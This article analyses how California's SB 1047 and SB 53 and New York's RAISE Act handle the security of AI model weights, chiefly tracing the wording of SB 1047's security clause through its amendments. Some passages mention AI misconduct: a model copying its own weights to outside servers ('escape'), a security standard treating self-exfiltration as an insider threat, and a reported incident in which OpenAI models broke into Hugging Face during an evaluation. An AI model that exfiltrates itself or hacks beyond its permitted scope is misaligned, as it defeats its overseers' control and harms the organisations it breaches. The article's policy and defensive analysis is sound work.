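# Protection of AI model weights in California and New York frontier AI laws

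## Model weights and the three state bills

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They determine how the model responds to input, and anyone with a full copy can run or alter the model without its developer. In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models, all of which deal with the security of weights. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. The second, SB 53, has been in force in California since January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. It applies from January 1, 2027.

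SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their model weights. SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act instead require the largest developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish.

### What a copied set of weights is worth

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in an artificial intelligence model" that is adjusted in training and helps turn inputs into outputs. A large model has billions of these numbers, stored in ordinary computer files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence published in February 2026, puts the cost of developing a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the chips and software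 to run the model.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers of a closed model reach it through an app or a programming interface, where the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut people off. Stolen weights come without these controls. They retain the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, but a determined person can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, which anyone may download, but the technique doesn't depend on how a person got the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people who stole weights would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers toward caution.

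A leak is also permanent. A hosting site can take down a leaked model, which stops casual users, but it cannot delete copies that people have already stored. The developer also cannot patch those copies when it discovers a flaw.

A developer can gather model weights on a few guarded servers, which makes them easier to defend. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This difference is probably part of why a legislature can single out weights for protection. The two assets overlap somewhat, since someone who obtains the weights can also learn some of the techniques that produced them.

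### How weights get out

Model weights can leave a developer's control in four main ways. An outsider can steal them by breaking into the developer's network or a data center, or by compromising a supplier. An insider with legitimate access can copy them. Staff can release them by accident. A model that acts on its own, with enough access to the computers it runs on, could send its weights elsewhere. The California Legislature covered all four in SB 1047's definition of a safety incident, which includes the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights.

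Security engineers now plan for the possibility that a model will escape. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, though the first draft has no countermeasures specific to it. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports a related incident that did not involve a loss of weights. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during an evaluation.

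Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report in which RAND, a US research organization, called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote it, the report identified 38 ways to attack weights, sorted attackers into classes from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and defined five security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scheme, matching the five levels to five classes of attacker. On this view, calling weights "secure" means little without naming the attacker.

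Probably no AI developer today can stop the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues' draft for "SL5", the highest of RAND's levels, covers defense against operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. Their task force, which includes security engineers from the leading labs, hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for drastic measures: a network with no outside connections, buildings that meet standards for handling US intelligence secrets, and a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, to prevent theft even if other defenses fail. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 industry leaders,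 officials and other experts, concludes that no company can handle state-backed threats alone. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could gain from more spending on it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches much the same conclusion, and notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. It also records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though this is only mildly reassuring because a capable state intruder would try to leave no trace.

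### Protective duties and disclosure duties

A legislature that wants developers to guard their weights can impose two different kinds of duty.

A law that imposes a protective duty requires a developer to put security measures in place and sets the standard for judging them. For example, SB 1047 would have required a developer to implement reasonable cybersecurity protections before it began training a covered model, which the bill defined as one above certain computing and cost thresholds.

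A disclosure duty requires a developer to publicly describe its security practices, whether or not the law sets a minimum for them. For example, the final RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

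A bill can combine direct requirements with disclosure duties. SB 1047, for example, would also have required developers to publish a redacted copy of their safety plan. A legislature can also require developers to follow the documents they publish. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), New York's final text does this by requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. The developer still writes the framework, but breaking it then violates the law.

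### The three bills in order

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Governor's Office presented SB 53 as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education.

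The SB 1047 dates below come from the bill itself and two bill-tracking pages, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The SB 53 dates up to its signing come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and the New York dates come from Wiley Rein.

| Date | Bill | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 7, 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill |
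| August 28–29, 2024 | SB 1047 | The Assembly passes it and the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes |
| September 29, 2024 | SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it |
| January 7, 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act | The New York legislature passes it |
| September 29, 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs it, a year to the day after the veto |
| December 19, 2025 | RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signs it after agreeing on changes with legislators |
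| January 2026 | SB 53 | The law takes effect |
| March 27, 2026 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs the bill that rewrites it |
| January 1, 2027 | RAISE Act | The rewritten act takes effect |

New York is preparing to apply its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened registration for large developers on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, state attorney general Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

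### How the text of a bill changes

A California bill starts in one house, where committees and then the full chamber can amend it, before going through the same process in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The final text passed by both houses, called the enrolled bill, goes to the governor. If the governor signs it, the Secretary of State files it under a chapter number. SB 53 is Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025.

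LegiScan lists seven rounds of amendments to SB 53, three in the Senate and four in the Assembly. The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025. In September, after the Assembly's four rounds, the Senate voted 29 to 8 to concur in the amended version.

The text of SB 1047 also changed after the Senate first approved it on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for a June hearing, carries the heading "as proposed to be amended" because it covers a text that had not yet been printed as a version of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists a new version on June 20, two days after that hearing, and others on July 3, August 19 and August 22, before the enrolled version of September 3. The enrolled bill gives August 29 as the date it passed the Senate, which is the date of the concurrence vote rather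 than the May vote. Claims about what SB 1047 required therefore need a version date, because a quotation from June may not match the September text.

In New York, a bill's text can also change after the governor has signed it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by a group that follows New York state government, describes the practice. A governor who dislikes part of a bill agrees to sign it if the legislature will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that alters the first. The governor, the leaders of the two houses and the bill's sponsors negotiate the amendment in private. As far as the group knows, the deal is not legally binding. The amendment has its own bill number, usually passes between January and March, and also needs the governor's signature. It may correct a wrong cross-reference or undo most of what the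 original bill set out to do. The original text is the law until the governor signs the amendment.

Two versions of the RAISE Act were in circulation over the winter of 2025–26, the enacted text and an agreed revision. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a law firm alert written after the December signing, noted that the governor's revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), dated January 2, described the agreed version, which applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but noted that the enacted statute used computing-cost thresholds instead. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, and the second chamber passed it on March 11. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the text that Hochul signed in December was due to take effect on March 19, 2026.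 If that is right, the original act was in effect for eight days before she signed its replacement on March 27.

### Seven questions for each clause

The weight-security clauses in these texts are short, and small differences in wording matter a lot. Seven questions bring them out:

- Whom does the clause bind? The test can be the computing power behind a model, what the training cost, or the developer's yearly revenue.
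- From when does it apply? A duty that starts before training covers the weights from the moment they exist. One that starts at release leaves a gap in which a thief could take a finished model.
- Which weights does it cover? A clause may reach every copy the developer controls, including modified ones, or only the weights it has not released.
- Against whom must the developer guard them? Some texts name advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded intruders who pursue a target over time, often on behalf of a state. A clause may also leave out insiders, accidents or the model itself.
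- To what standard? The law can demand measures that are "reasonable" or "appropriate", which an outsider can dispute, or it can leave the level of security to the developer.
- Who checks? Candidates include an outside auditor, the attorney general and a specialized state office, and it matters whether they can look before anything goes wrong.
- What follows a breach? Under the final New York act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but what counts as a violation depends on whether the duty was to protect the weights or to describe their protection.

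## The security duty in SB 1047 as passed

SB 1047 sets out its security duty in one sentence, section 22603(a)(1) of the text that the California Legislature enrolled on September 3, 2024. The bill required a developer to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before starting to train a covered model. These protections had to guard against unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it after training, and they had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from advanced persistent threats. The sentence doesn't mention weights, but a developer couldn't protect the model without protecting its weights.

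Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no court interpreted this sentence. Its meaning has to be inferred from the bill's definitions, similar laws and close readings from 2024.

### The clause phrase by phrase

In American law, "reasonable" generally means what a careful person would do in the same situation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), points out that this standard allows weighing costs against benefits and does not require proving a system safe or taking every possible precaution. Californians already owe each other this kind of care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cites a section of the state's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care". That rule applies once someone has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 required the security measures in advance.

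California has a similar test for personal data. Under the state's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, as the California Legislature summarized it in a 2019–20 bill, consumers can sue if thieves take their data because a business failed to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information". The 2019–20 bill proposed to make this test more concrete by pointing to specified security standards. SB 1047 did not tie its test to such standards. Developers would have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but they would have chosen the measures themselves. The state's Government Operations Agency would have added its own guidance by January 2027, which Mowshowitz reads as advisory, not binding.

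The bill doesn't define the familiar phrase "administrative, technical, and physical". The Senate Judiciary Committee used nearly the same words in its analysis of a different California bill, on businesses that process personal information with high-risk AI systems. Administrative protections are rules about people, such as closing an employee's accounts on the day they leave. Technical protections use software and hardware, for example to encrypt the files that hold the weights. Physical protections include a server room that opens only to a few staff badges. A developer needs all three, because encryption does little to stop an employee who has the key.

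The clause lists three things to prevent. "Unauthorized access" covers an outsider who breaks in. "Misuse" probably covers an insider who is allowed to handle the weights but copies them for a rival. The bill defines "post-training modification" broadly, as any change to what the model can do, whether by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. An intruder could do some of this on the developer's own machines without taking a copy, so a developer that guarded only against theft would not have met the duty.

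The wording of the security clause fits accidents and escapes less well. Unlike the bill's definition of a safety incident, it doesn't mention the "inadvertent release" or "escape" of weights. A court could probably have treated an accidental leak as unauthorized access, since the people downloading the weights would have had no permission. It is less clear whether a model that copied itself to an outside server would have gained unauthorized access to its own weights.

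The duty extended to "all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". A derivative could be an exact copy, so the clause covered backups and copies on other servers as well as the original. The limit to copies the developer controls matters most for open-weight models. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August 2024 text, explains that a developer who has released a model's weights doesn't control the copies other people use. The guide is discussing the bill's shutdown requirement, but the security clause uses the same phrase. A stolen copy has also left the developer's control, so the duty was to prevent the theft and did not include pursuing the copy afterwards.

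Read literally, the definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used at most 3 × 10^25 computing operations but cost more than $10 million. This would exclude the cheap fine-tuning that developers do all the time. The *Summary* and Mowshowitz instead treat cheaply modified copies as derivatives, for which the original developer stays responsible. The literal reading would probably have made little difference to security, because a developer's own fine-tuned model still comes from a training run large enough to make it a covered model.

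Protections also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". This made the duty a sliding scale: a model that could help someone build a biological weapon called for stronger security than one that could not. The bill's main concern was critical harm, which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
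- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

The security clause refers to "risks" without limiting them to critical harm, so lesser dangers could have counted too.

The bill defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary that attacks in several ways, including hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Its typical aim is to get into an organization's computer systems and stay there, to steal information or disrupt the organization's work. The definition doesn't mention governments, although state intelligence services are the obvious example. The clause adds "other sophisticated actors", a term the bill doesn't define and that could include a well-organized criminal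 group.

As worded, the clause listed these attackers among the risks that a developer's protections had to suit, but it didn't require the developer to defeat them. It also set no security level of the kind RAND proposed, so a developer could tell which attackers to plan for but not how strong the defense had to be.

### Which developers had to comply, and from when

The duty applied to whoever carried out the initial training of a covered model. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so they could not have avoided the duty by owning cheaper chips. The duty did not depend on revenue, so a startup that trained a covered model had the same duty as Google.

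Someone could also become a developer by fine-tuning an existing covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The result counted as a new covered model, which the new developer had to protect. Anyone who did less fine-tuning had no security duty under the bill. Companies that ran large computing clusters had separate obligations, mainly to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. They didn't have to guard a customer's weights, so the developer remained legally responsible even when the weights were stored in someone else's data center.

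Few companies would have met these thresholds at first. In its June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Mowshowitz thought that at most one or two existing models had cost more than $100 million to train, and probably none. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from yearly inflation adjustments. Mowshowitz expected that 10^26 operations would soon cost less than $100 million. A model could then meet the computing threshold but fall outside the law because it cost too little to train, even though a thief would gain the same capabilities from it.

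The bill required developers to have security in place before they began training a model, along with a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. A later set of requirements, including safety tests, applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

There are good reasons to require security before training begins. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and a copy from near the end is worth almost as much as the finished model. An intruder who entered the network months earlier can wait for that copy. Starting the duty early also covered models that developers use internally and never release.

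The *Summary* describes the early requirements as applying "prior to and during training", but the enrolled text supports reading the security duty as continuing after training. It required protections for derivatives, most of which are created later, and it required developers to reevaluate their protections every year. The yearly review also eased a practical problem with the standard "appropriate in light of the risks". Before training, a developer can only estimate what a model will be able to do, so it would have had to choose its protections based on that estimate and strengthen them if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

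### How outsiders could have checked

The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail how it would meet each of its obligations, including the security clause. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. A rule that two named officers must approve every transfer of weights would have been specific enough, unlike a promise to "take security seriously." The developer also had to carry out the protocol as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

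The public would have seen a redacted version. The bill allowed developers to remove material only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Details of how a company defends its weights fall naturally under the first two, because they could help someone steal the weights, so the published version might have revealed little about security. The state attorney general could have requested the full text, and the bill exempted that copy from disclosure under California's public records law.

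The bill also required each developer, from January 1, 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with all of section 22603. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, and the report had to cover any failures to comply and the company's internal controls. Developers also had to publish a redacted version of this report and give the attorney general the full one on request. The Government Operations Agency had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so the first year's auditors might have had to decide for themselves how to judge whether security was "reasonable". Mowshowitz cites a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of finding an audit for less than $500,000, which is half a percent of the smallest training budget the bill covered.

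The chief technology officer or a more senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general. In it, the executive had to explain how they had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and which outside parties they had relied on. They also had to assess the risk that the protocol, even if followed, would not prevent critical harm. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's release, or of its first use for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. After that, yearly statements were required only while the model was in commercial or public use, or available for it. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal work would have sent only one statement, although the yearly audits would have continued.

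These checks could have exposed weak security before anyone exploited it, and the attorney general did not have to wait for a theft to read an audit report. The bill also protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking section 22603. A company's own security engineers often know best where its defenses are weak. The bill required reports of thefts and other safety incidents, but it did not create a state inspector to visit and test the defenses. Unless a report or a complaint prompted a closer look, the state would have relied on an auditor whom the developer chose and paid.

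### What a violation would have cost

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the security clause. Section 22606 of the California Legislature's enrolled text allowed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

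These penalties came with a condition. The violation had to occur in 2026 or later, and it had to do at least one of the following:

- cause death or bodily harm to another person
- cause harm to property
- cause the theft or misappropriation of property
- create an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

A developer whose careless security had not led to harm would therefore usually have paid no penalty. But the bill listed court orders separately, without this condition, so the attorney general could have asked a judge to order the developer to fix its security even if no one had ever tried to break in. Mowshowitz considers the condition for penalties "a high bar to clear", and he calls the loss of large fines before harm a big compromise because a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. This concern is especially strong for weights, since a leak is permanent.

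The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and legal costs. The bill left other laws in place, so people who suffered harm could still have sued under ordinary negligence law.

### Would stolen weights have triggered the penalty?

If a developer neglects its security and an intruder copies the weights, but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone, the attorney general's ability to seek the 10 percent penalty depends largely on whether the copying is "theft or misappropriation of property". The bill doesn't answer this directly, so what follows is interpretation.

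There is a good case that the theft of a developer's model weights counts as theft or misappropriation of property under the bill's penalty section. The weights are a valuable asset belonging to the developer, and "misappropriation" is the usual legal word for wrongfully taking a trade secret. The bill's definition of a safety incident also uses the words "theft, misappropriation" for the loss of model weights. The penalty section requires bodily harm to be to "another human" but places no such limit on property, which suggests that the developer's own property could count. The Legislature also directed that the act be interpreted liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which was to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

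On the other hand, the list seems to be about harm to other people. It would be a little strange to fine a company for being robbed, and a court might have concluded that "property" meant the property of third parties, such as money that criminals steal with a model's help. The drafters also mentioned weights explicitly elsewhere in the bill, but not here.

The first reading is probably better, mainly because of the repeated wording. Even under the second, the attorney general could have argued that a dangerous model held by a hostile group is an imminent threat to public safety, though that would have depended on the model and on who took it. Under either reading, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer's violation caused the theft. The penalty would have been hard to justify if the intruder would have succeeded even against reasonable protections.

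### Can a law require defenses against states?

*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from when the bill was on its way to the governor, objects to the bill's reference to advanced persistent threats. It argues that no one can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because all software has flaws and all organizations employ people, and attackers can exploit both. The post points to heavily fortified networks that intruders breached during Russia's war in Ukraine.

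The critic adds that a developer depends on many suppliers, any of which could let an attacker in. The auditor that the bill required would also make a good target, since most employees would readily open an attachment from their own auditor. Security software companies, in contrast, disclaim nearly all liability in their license terms. On this view, the bill would have punished AI developers for failures they couldn't prevent, and legislators should regulate software vendors first.

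One critic's post about SB 1047 quotes an old draft of the bill. The version it quotes omits the word "reasonable" from the security clause, starts audits in 2028 and allows percentage fines even without any harm, all of which matches the California Legislature's text of July 3, 2024. By August 22, the security clause included "reasonable" and was identical to the one in the enrolled bill, according to a comparison of the Legislature's versions. The post therefore overstates what a hacked developer would have faced under the bill that reached the governor.

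Even the older wording did not impose strict liability, meaning liability for a bad outcome regardless of how careful the developer had been. As commenters on the post pointed out, the clause required a developer to implement appropriate protections. One wrote that labs would face fines if they failed to implement them, "not if they get compromised." The enrolled wording makes this clearer. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, summarized the duty as one to have protections "reasonably designed" to prevent unauthorized access, which describes the quality of the protections rather than their result.

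Another commenter noted that large AI companies can negotiate contracts and buy insurance. Security vendors would make poor insurers, because a single flaw in a vendor's product could affect all its customers at once and bankrupt the vendor.

The critic answered that an investigation after a break-in would almost certainly blame the developer. This worry has some merit. Because the large penalties applied only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat, a court would usually have judged a developer's security knowing that a break-in had occurred, and defenses tend to look worse once they have failed. The bill gave developers some protection against hindsight. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models. The phrase "reasonable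 care" appears elsewhere in section 22603 but not in the security clause, though a court would probably have considered these factors anyway. A developer that matched its peers would have had a decent defense, but if the whole industry had weak security, weak security might have passed as reasonable.

A harder problem is that the clause's two standards could conflict. Protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" as well as "reasonable", and only reasonableness depends partly on what is feasible. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the only appropriate defense might be one that could stop a major state, which probably no developer has today. On a strict reading, a developer without such a defense could not lawfully have started training the model. A court would more likely have limited the duty to what was reasonable, requiring the developer to do what a careful company could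 do against a state attacker, even if the attacker might still succeed.

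## How amendments changed the SB 1047 clause

When Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, its security clause required developers to prevent the theft of model weights. The clause that reached the governor in September no longer mentioned weights, but it applied to more developers and covered more copies of each model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made most of these changes when it rewrote the clause in June. Amendments in August added the word "reasonable" and changed what a court could do about a violation.

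LegiScan lists twelve versions of the bill. The clause took three main forms:

| Text | Names the weights? | Can developers exempt models they judge safe? | Covers copies? | Says "reasonable"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 7, April 8, April 16 and June 5 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| June 18 (committee's proposed text) | No | No | Yes, if the developer controls them | No |
| August 22 and September 3 | No | No | Yes, if the developer controls them | Yes |

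### The clause as introduced

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to protect a covered model against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. This included keeping the model weights in its custody safe from "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape". As in the final bill, the protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from advanced persistent threats.

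No version of the clause was more explicit about weights than this one. It covered break-ins, disloyal employees, accidents and a model that copies itself to outside systems. The only releases it required developers to prevent were "inadvertent" ones, so a company that published its weights on purpose would not have violated the clause, though other parts of the bill might have prevented it from publishing them.

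The wording did not change in the Senate. The California Legislature's texts of April 8, April 16 and June 5 all contain the same sentence. The June 5 text came two weeks after the Senate first approved the bill.

### How a model could escape the duty

Until June, the clause did not bind every developer of a covered model. Under the introduced text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which would exempt it from the clause. To make one, it had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable mass-casualty or very costly harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that others might make to the model after training.

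A developer that made this determination would certify it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, and would then have no duty under the security clause. A developer could also reach the same conclusion after training, by testing the finished model, and the duty would end at that point.

The California Legislature's April 16 text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The June 5 text loosened the test. A developer previously had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, but now needed only to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have one or come close to having one. The text specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty.

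Under the June 5 text, a developer could exempt a new model from the security duty by comparing it with a reference model. The new model had to score lower on all relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. The reference could be a model below the bill's thresholds that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or another exempt model, so one large exempt model could serve as the reference for exempting weaker ones.

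This suited weight security poorly, because the developer had to predict the abilities of a model that didn't exist yet. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. That might be adequate for a dangerous model still on the developer's servers. But an intruder could have copied the weights during training, when the developer had no duty under the bill to guard them, and stopping the original would not affect the copy.

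The June 5 text also narrowed the definition of a covered model. Earlier texts included models expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if they were trained with less computing power. The June 5 text dropped this performance test and added the $100 million cost threshold that the final bill kept. A developer that reached the same capabilities for less than that therefore had no security duty.

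### Why the committee abolished the exemption

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its amendments in the staff analysis for its June 18 hearing. The analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, as arguing that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but couldn't tell without training it.

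The second half of this complaint was overstated. The exemption had been optional since April, so an unsure developer could have accepted the full set of duties and started training. The first half was right, and the committee's staff agreed that the timing was confusing. But they resolved it by removing the exemption and keeping the duties, which the Chamber probably did not want. They also thought it made little sense to exempt some models above a certain computing threshold when the bill treated all such models as inherently risky.

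After this change, every developer of a covered model had to meet the security requirement. The most dangerous models were never supposed to qualify for the exemption, so the change mainly improved security where a developer guessed wrong or judged its own model too generously.

### Dropping the weights and adding the copies

The committee also rewrote the security sentence. It deleted the passage about theft, release and escape of the weights, and extended the duty from the covered model to "all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer".

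The extension closed a loophole in the earlier texts, which counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative and applied the security duty only to non-derivative models. The committee's staff pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt from most of the bill.

This loophole could have been serious for weight security, because a thief could use any copy of the model, and developers keep backups and run many copies at once to serve customers. The old passage about weights would have helped somewhat, since an exact copy has the same weights as the original and stealing it is arguably theft of the covered model's weights. That argument is weaker for a fine-tuned version, which has different weights, and customers normally use a fine-tuned version. The June wording covered both exact copies and fine-tuned versions.

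Limiting the clause to derivatives "controlled by the developer" also helped open-weight developers. The old clause required protection against unsafe modification of the covered model, but how this applied to copies that other people had legally downloaded was unclear. Under the June text, those copies were derivatives outside the developer's control, so the clause did not apply to them.

The staff analysis explains most of the committee's amendments individually but gives no reason for deleting the passage about weights. Its closest explanation is a general note that the committee updated language throughout the bill "to clarify the bill's scope and requirements".

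If the deletion only tidied the wording, little was lost, because the passage began with "including" and so gave examples of a broader duty that remained in place. Some legislative staff seem to have read it this way already. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), summarized the clause as a duty to prevent unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, and did not mention the weights.

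A court could have read the deletion as narrowing the security clause, because judges sometimes infer that legislators meant to exclude what the deleted words covered. The June text kept the full list of theft, release and escape in its definition of a safety incident, which makes the list's absence from the security clause more noticeable. The deletion matters most for a model that copies itself to an outside server, which the remaining wording may not cover. A developer sued over such an escape could have argued that the Legislature had considered the word "escape" and taken it out.

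The June amendments probably strengthened the clause overall. They made its coverage of escapes less certain, but they protected more models, and more copies of each, against theft, which is the more familiar danger.

### Two quieter changes in June

The committee made another change that may have weakened the bill more than deleting the passage did. The earlier texts required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practices. If either body had published a standard for guarding the weights of dangerous models, developers would probably have had to follow it. This was the bill's best way to require a concrete level of security. From June onward, the committee's text required developers only to "consider" applicable guidance, so they could read such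 a standard and choose something else.

The committee also changed which thefts a developer had to report. In February, any theft of a covered model's weights counted as a safety incident, which the developer had to report to the state within 72 hours. By April 8, thefts of models with a positive safety determination no longer counted. The committee removed that exception along with the exemption itself, but counted an incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

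This condition probably made little difference for a highly dangerous model, where almost any theft raises the risk. But it gave a developer more room not to report the theft of a less capable model, or a theft by someone with no obvious wish to cause mass harm. For example, a company whose weights were stolen by a commercial rival might have concluded that it did not have to report the theft. By September the definition also covered the weights of derivatives, matching the security clause.

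### Where "reasonable" came from

The word "reasonable" was probably added to the clause in the August 19 version. It is missing from the committee's June text and the July 3 text but appears in the August 22 text. LegiScan lists only the August 19 version between the last two, so the word first appeared either there or on August 22. The August 22 amendments "appear to be limited to" the membership of a supervisory board, according to a weekly summary of state bills on LexBlog.

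The August 19 text carried out a package of amendments that Wiener had agreed to by August 15, when an Assembly committee voted 11 to 3 to pass the amended bill, according to FastDemocracy (2024). Nathan Calvin described the package in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he wrote as a supporter. He doesn't mention the security clause, but he explains that the amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill because models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. The new word in the security clause fits that pattern and was probably part of the same effort.

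The change was a modest concession, since neither the old wording nor the new required the protections to succeed. It mainly gave developers a firmer basis for arguing that cost and feasibility count.

### What Anthropic and open-source developers got

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Wiener for changes to the bill. In an August 15 statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", though not everything the company had requested. In a later statement quoted by CIO Dive, he said he had worked on the bill all year with Anthropic, open-source advocates and others.

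It is less clear which changes came from Anthropic. Calvin credits the package of amendments to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" but doesn't say who asked for which. Neither he nor Wiener connects Anthropic with the wording of the security clause in these statements.

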